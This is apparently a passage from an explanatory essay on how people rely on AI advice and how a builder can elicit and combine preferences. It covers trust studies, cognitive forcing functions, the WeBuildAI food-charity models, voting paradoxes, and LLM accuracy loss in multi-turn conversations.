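*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more resistant to an assistant that had misled them only when they learned the correct answers. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for one of the answers. When they learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Someone who accepts a faulty plan for a lock may wait two weeks for such feedback, until they learn about the late bracket.

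*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some with access to an AI assistant. Compared with people who had no assistant, those with one were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them far more likely to override wrong advice, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

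People can also stay involved in the work without checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained confident, because they had run only general checks or had misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one regular user of such tools said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". People can answer questions about what they want just as mindlessly.

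### Getting people to check again

One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think about a result before they can accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, compared with simply explaining the advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error such as a missing step. Some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if its most important step failed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was significant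 only against the "what if" group, not the group with no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who identified assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than those who got no prompt. These results only weakly support the paper's recommendation of the assumptions prompt. People rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, so their ratings were again a poor guide to what worked.

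A warning can also make people too suspicious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a model's advice with 400 people: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving the answer implicit. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

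Zheng and colleagues suggest asking people, after they read the recommendation, to compare it with their requirements. For the yarn shop, "How long does this page hold a skein?" would be a better final question than "Are you happy with the page?", because the owner has to look at the page to answer it. They also suggest that the assistant take more care when checking the topics it has asked about, since people are least likely to find errors there. They haven't tested either idea.

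*U-Define* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) tested a related system for planning things like holidays and dinner parties. Users mark each condition as a hard rule or a soft preference. The system translates the hard rules into logic and uses software to check the plan against them, while a language model judges the plan against the preferences. In the test, 12 everyday users needed fewer rounds of corrections and were more satisfied with this system than with a version that had neither kind of condition.

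The software sometimes misread a rule or missed a violation, and users found these errors much harder to forgive than an unmet preference. They had expected the system to always enforce the hard rules, so they may have checked those rules less carefully. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained in the plans that users accepted.

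## Whether separate answers add up to what a person wants

Answers that are each right may not fit together, so the result can be wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. This matters most when a machine turns a few dozen answers into a rule and applies it to cases the person never saw. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built such rules with people connected to a food charity, then asked them whether the rules represented their views.

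### A food charity's 23 models

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but first it had to decide how much extra driving was acceptable to reach people in greater need.

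The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each made 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons between possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, poverty rate, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. The system fitted a weight to each factor. In a second session, people wrote their own rule by giving points to the factors. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned model.

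Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people with results for both, the learned model predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rule 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper from the same project, reported roughly 90% accuracy. Some of the remaining errors probably come from people changing their answers, which Boerstler and colleagues found they often do on close calls. The comparison also slightly favours the learned model, because many people had trained it after writing their rule.

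Participants then saw graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, along with every test case on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Of the 15 who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model as better representing their beliefs, and five chose their own rule. Four of the five felt that their rule weighed the factors better. For example, a learned model could give steadily more points to larger organisations, which the person didn't want. The fifth ran a shelter and food pantry. The learned model predicted 90% of his choices and his own rule only 76%, but he chose the rule because he thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

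The two methods also brought out different priorities. One staff member's comparisons gave a lot of weight to travel time, because they reminded her of her daily work, while her written rule favoured poverty and income. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons, but she wouldn't have discovered the conflict if she had used only one method.

Lee and colleagues combined the models using the *Borda rule*. Each model ranks all m possible recipients, and the recipient in position k gets m − k points. Suppose one model ranks three recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins. Participants thought some groups should count more, and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

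In a simulation using records of 1,760 past donations, the combined algorithm gave about 20% of donations to the half of recipients who got the fewest, compared with about 5% under the staff's decisions. The median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation doesn't show how recipients or volunteers would have reacted. The algorithm recommends twelve recipients and a dispatcher picks one. The twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices too.

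### Correct answers that produce the wrong website

A compromise that is nobody's first choice can be reasonable when people disagree. But one person's answers can also combine into something she would never choose. Take a site owner who is deciding whether customers should have accounts and whether they should be able to pay online. She values the four possible sites like this:

| | No payments | Payments |
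|---|---|---|
| **No accounts** | 8 | 1 |
| **Accounts** | 2 | 10 |

If a seller's website has both accounts and payments, customers can buy things and follow their orders. If it has neither, she has a simple page that works. But accounts alone make people log in for no reason, and payments alone leave her matching money to customers by hand.

The builder asks the client whether customers should be able to pay on the site. She pictures a site without accounts, where adding payments would lower its value to her from 8 to 1, and says no. Later the builder asks about accounts. She pictures a site with payments, where adding accounts would raise the value from 1 to 10, and says yes. The builder delivers a site with accounts but no payments, which is worth 2 to her.

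Both answers were correct for the site she had in mind, so a better estimate of her error rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal it either, because she could give the same answers every time.

### When separate questions are safe

A person's preferences are *separable* if the option they prefer for each feature doesn't depend on what is chosen for the others. The site owner's preferences aren't separable, because adding payments lowers the site's value by 7 if it has no accounts and raises it by 8 if it does.

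Choosing question by question gives the best result if preferences are separable, the answers are correct, and any combination of options is possible. Changing one feature at a time to the option she prefers turns any other site into the one her answers describe. None of these changes makes the site worse, so the final site is at least as good as the original.

This condition is weaker than the one the Analytic Hierarchy Process needs, because the values don't have to add up. Suppose the site is worth 1 with neither feature, 2 with payments alone, 3 with accounts alone and 10 with both. Each feature improves the site whether or not the other is there, so she can safely answer the questions separately, even though the two features are worth far more together.

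Separate yes-or-no answers aren't enough when there is a budget. If a client wants all ten features on offer but can afford only three, the builder can't tell from ten yeses which three to include.

Decisions can depend on earlier ones too. If the food charity always sent donations to the neediest pantry, each delivery would look right on its own, but one pantry would get everything. The comparisons therefore showed people how recently and how often each recipient had received food.

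A builder can check whether a shop owner's choices about two features are connected by asking about one of them twice: "Should customers be able to pay if they have accounts? And if they don't?" If her answers differ, the builder has to settle the two features together. Ten features form 45 pairs, too many to check this way, so the builder has to guess which ones are connected. A language model could probably guess well for accounts and payments, but it may not know about a connection specific to one shop.

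### Majorities for something nobody chose

Groups have a similar problem. In 1998, Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker described the *paradox of multiple elections*, in which few or no voters voted for the combination that wins a series of separate votes. Suppose three regular customers vote separately on whether to add a newsletter, a forum and a pattern library to the yarn shop's site, and each wants a different two of the three. Every feature wins by two votes to one, so the site gets all three, a combination nobody voted for.

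In the *discursive dilemma*, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002, the majority's answers contradict each other. Suppose three co-owners agree that the shop should ship orders if, and only if, it has room to pack them and postage is affordable:

| | Is there room? | Is postage affordable? | Should the shop ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second owner | Yes | No | No |
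| Third owner | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each owner's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for shipping but rejects shipping itself. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all people alike and all questions alike. In practice, the owners could vote only on the reasons, in which case the shop would ship, or only on the conclusion, in which case it would not ship.

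The three rows could also be one owner's answers on three different days. A builder who asks every question three times and takes the majority answer to each would get a contradiction, even though the owner's answers were consistent on each day. Repeating questions helps with random errors, but the builder still has to check that the majority answers are consistent with each other.

### Forty choices that are each probably right

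Even when preferences are separable, small errors can accumulate. If a person makes 40 independent choices and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two of the 40 choices are wrong. If those two are the colour of a button and the format of the opening hours, the site is still good and the owner can fix them in minutes. But if the choices are the conditions in a payment program, and any wrong condition would make it charge customers twice, the program is usable only if all 40 are right, and the chance of that is 13%.

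Errors accumulate in this way only when each answer settles something different. The 900 comparisons for the backflip all helped fit the same reward function, so many mistakes could cancel out. Mistakes can also partly cancel out when 23 models vote on the same donation.

To have a 95% chance of getting all 40 choices right, the owner would need to be right 99.87% of the time on each. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer makes each choice about 99.3% reliable, if her errors are independent. This raises the chance of a perfect result to about 75%, but takes 120 answers. She could instead answer each question once and then review the whole list. If she catches four errors in five, the chance of a perfect result is about 67%, and if she catches only half, it is about 36%. A careful review is nearly as good as two more rounds of questions, and probably much faster.

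Errors in separate answers often share a cause, such as a misunderstood word. For the same average error rate, this makes both a perfect result and a very bad one more likely than if the errors were independent.

### Instructions given in pieces

A language model can also fail to combine answers that fit together. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same 600 instructions, each either in full or in pieces over several messages. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that hasn't been told about the melting may answer three hours and then have to abandon that answer when the last piece arrives.

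Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time with the full instruction and 46.0% of the time when it came in pieces. Models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Most of the loss came from unreliability. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. The models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the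 problem.

Newer models do better but still lose a lot. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested the tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o.

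In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, even though they presented the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives the first figure as 92.7%, which doesn't match its scores for the separate tasks.) They argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation leaves out information about what the user wants. This seems too strong, since the user has supplied every piece by the end, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message.

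Other recent tests use longer exchanges. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge didn't see the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests.

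A model's own earlier replies cause some of its failures. When Li and colleagues replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged", scores rose by 2.7 points on average. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. It helped most when the model had to choose the right commands for a piece of software, and hurt when the model had to write code, perhaps because its earlier drafts were useful.

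Restating everything at the end of the conversation helps more. In Laban's study, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it got when given the same pieces in a single opening message. Starting a new conversation is therefore better. The Decoder reports that the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests first, then opening the new chat with that summary.

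But the summary has to be good. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, adding a plain summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to only 54.7%. Rewriting the conversation as one complete request, using rules learned from earlier failures, raised it to 73.9%. A plain summary can mix the user's answers with the model's guesses, whereas one of those rules was to use only details the user had provided and ignore the assistant's replies.

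For the yarn shop, the builder should save the owner's answers as she gives them and pass them all to the model in one message when it's time to build. An interviewer that only asks questions until then also has fewer chances to rely too heavily on an early draft. The tree of choices already works roughly this way.

### Survey choices and real votes

The food charity's test compared people's models with more hypothetical choices. A stricter test compares hypothetical choices with real decisions. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto ran one in 2015, using Swiss municipalities that had held referendums on individual residents' citizenship applications. Voters had received an official description of each applicant, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, had affected the votes.

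They then showed people from the same population hypothetical applicants with the same kinds of characteristics. Several survey designs came close to the real results. The best, a conjoint design that showed two applicants side by side, gave estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

This is strong evidence that hypothetical choices can reveal what matters to people in real ones, even on a subject where they might want to hide their views. But the results match on average across many people, so errors about individuals could cancel out. Voters also judged complete applicants in both settings, so the study supports asking people about whole options more than asking about one feature at a time.

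The tree of choices combined separate answers into whole websites, but people rated these only a little higher than websites built without asking any questions.

### Asking about combinations

A person comparing whole options no longer has to imagine the missing features. But the usual analysis reduces these comparisons to one average effect per feature, which can bring the problem back. In the accounts example, payments change the site's value by −7 without accounts and +8 with them, for an average of +0.5. Accounts change it by −6 without payments and +9 with them, for an average of +1.5. Both averages are positive, so in this case the builder includes both features and gets the best site.

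That result was lucky. If accounts alone were worth 6 instead of 2, payments would have an average effect of −1.5 and accounts +3.5. The builder would then deliver a site with accounts alone, worth 6, even though the site with both would still be worth 10.

A model can avoid this by giving combinations of features their own weights, but it then needs more answers. Eight factors have 28 pairs, so a model with a weight for each factor and each pair has 36 weights to learn. When Lee and colleagues added combinations of factors to the food charity's models, predictions became less accurate as the combinations became more complex. They attribute this to having too few answers from each person to learn how the factors interact, so the result doesn't show that the factors were separable.

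It takes less work to ask only about the few features that are likely to be connected. The site owner could look at all four combinations of accounts and payments and pick one. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but if they form five connected pairs, she only has to make five such choices. If the builder groups the features wrongly, though, the original problem remains.

Stating the context also helps, but not always enough. Suppose the builder had followed her "no" to payments with "Since customers won't pay on the site, should they have accounts?" She would have said no and got the simple site, worth 8. She would still have missed the site with both features, worth 10, because adding either one alone makes the simple site worse, so she has to consider adding both at once.

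### Showing the whole and letting people change the rule

The owner would probably notice that the site had accounts but no payments as soon as she saw it finished. Reviewing the whole result can catch answers that don't fit together and small mistakes that have added up, although people may check less carefully after answering questions.

Reporting problems one at a time isn't enough. In the coding tasks that Liu and colleagues built from incomplete instructions, a simulated user saw one consequence of each faulty delivery, such as a customer being charged twice, and sent a new instruction. Even after four deliveries, the models did worse than when given the full specification. This is partly because of the test's design, which gave each task five requirements but let the user report at most three problems before the last delivery. A real owner could look over the whole site and list all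 its problems at once.

When the result is a rule, it may cover far too many cases to review. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by showing people the cases where their two models disagreed, where a review was most likely to change something. Similarly, a builder with two sites that both fit the owner's answers could show her only the pages that differ.

People can also correct the rule itself. One volunteer at the food charity had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones in his comparisons. While writing his rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter, and then answered new comparisons to see whether he could apply this consistently. The study didn't let people edit the learned weights directly, so it doesn't show whether editing them works better than answering more questions.

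An edited rule needs testing too, because people sometimes write rules they don't follow, as some did for email addresses. After an edit, the system could show the person a few cases where the outcome changed. If she dislikes the new outcomes, she can reconsider the rule or her earlier choices.

None of this helps when the questions leave something out. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this objection to algorithms that assign students to schools. It argues that individual preferences are a useful signal, but that people need more expressive ways to take part. A parent who ranks five schools can't use the ranking to ask for a better one nearby. At the food charity, the researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews, and the people who eat the food didn't take part. One staff member was glad that a dispatcher would still make the final decision, because a computer would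 never know which place loves peaches and makes pies with them.
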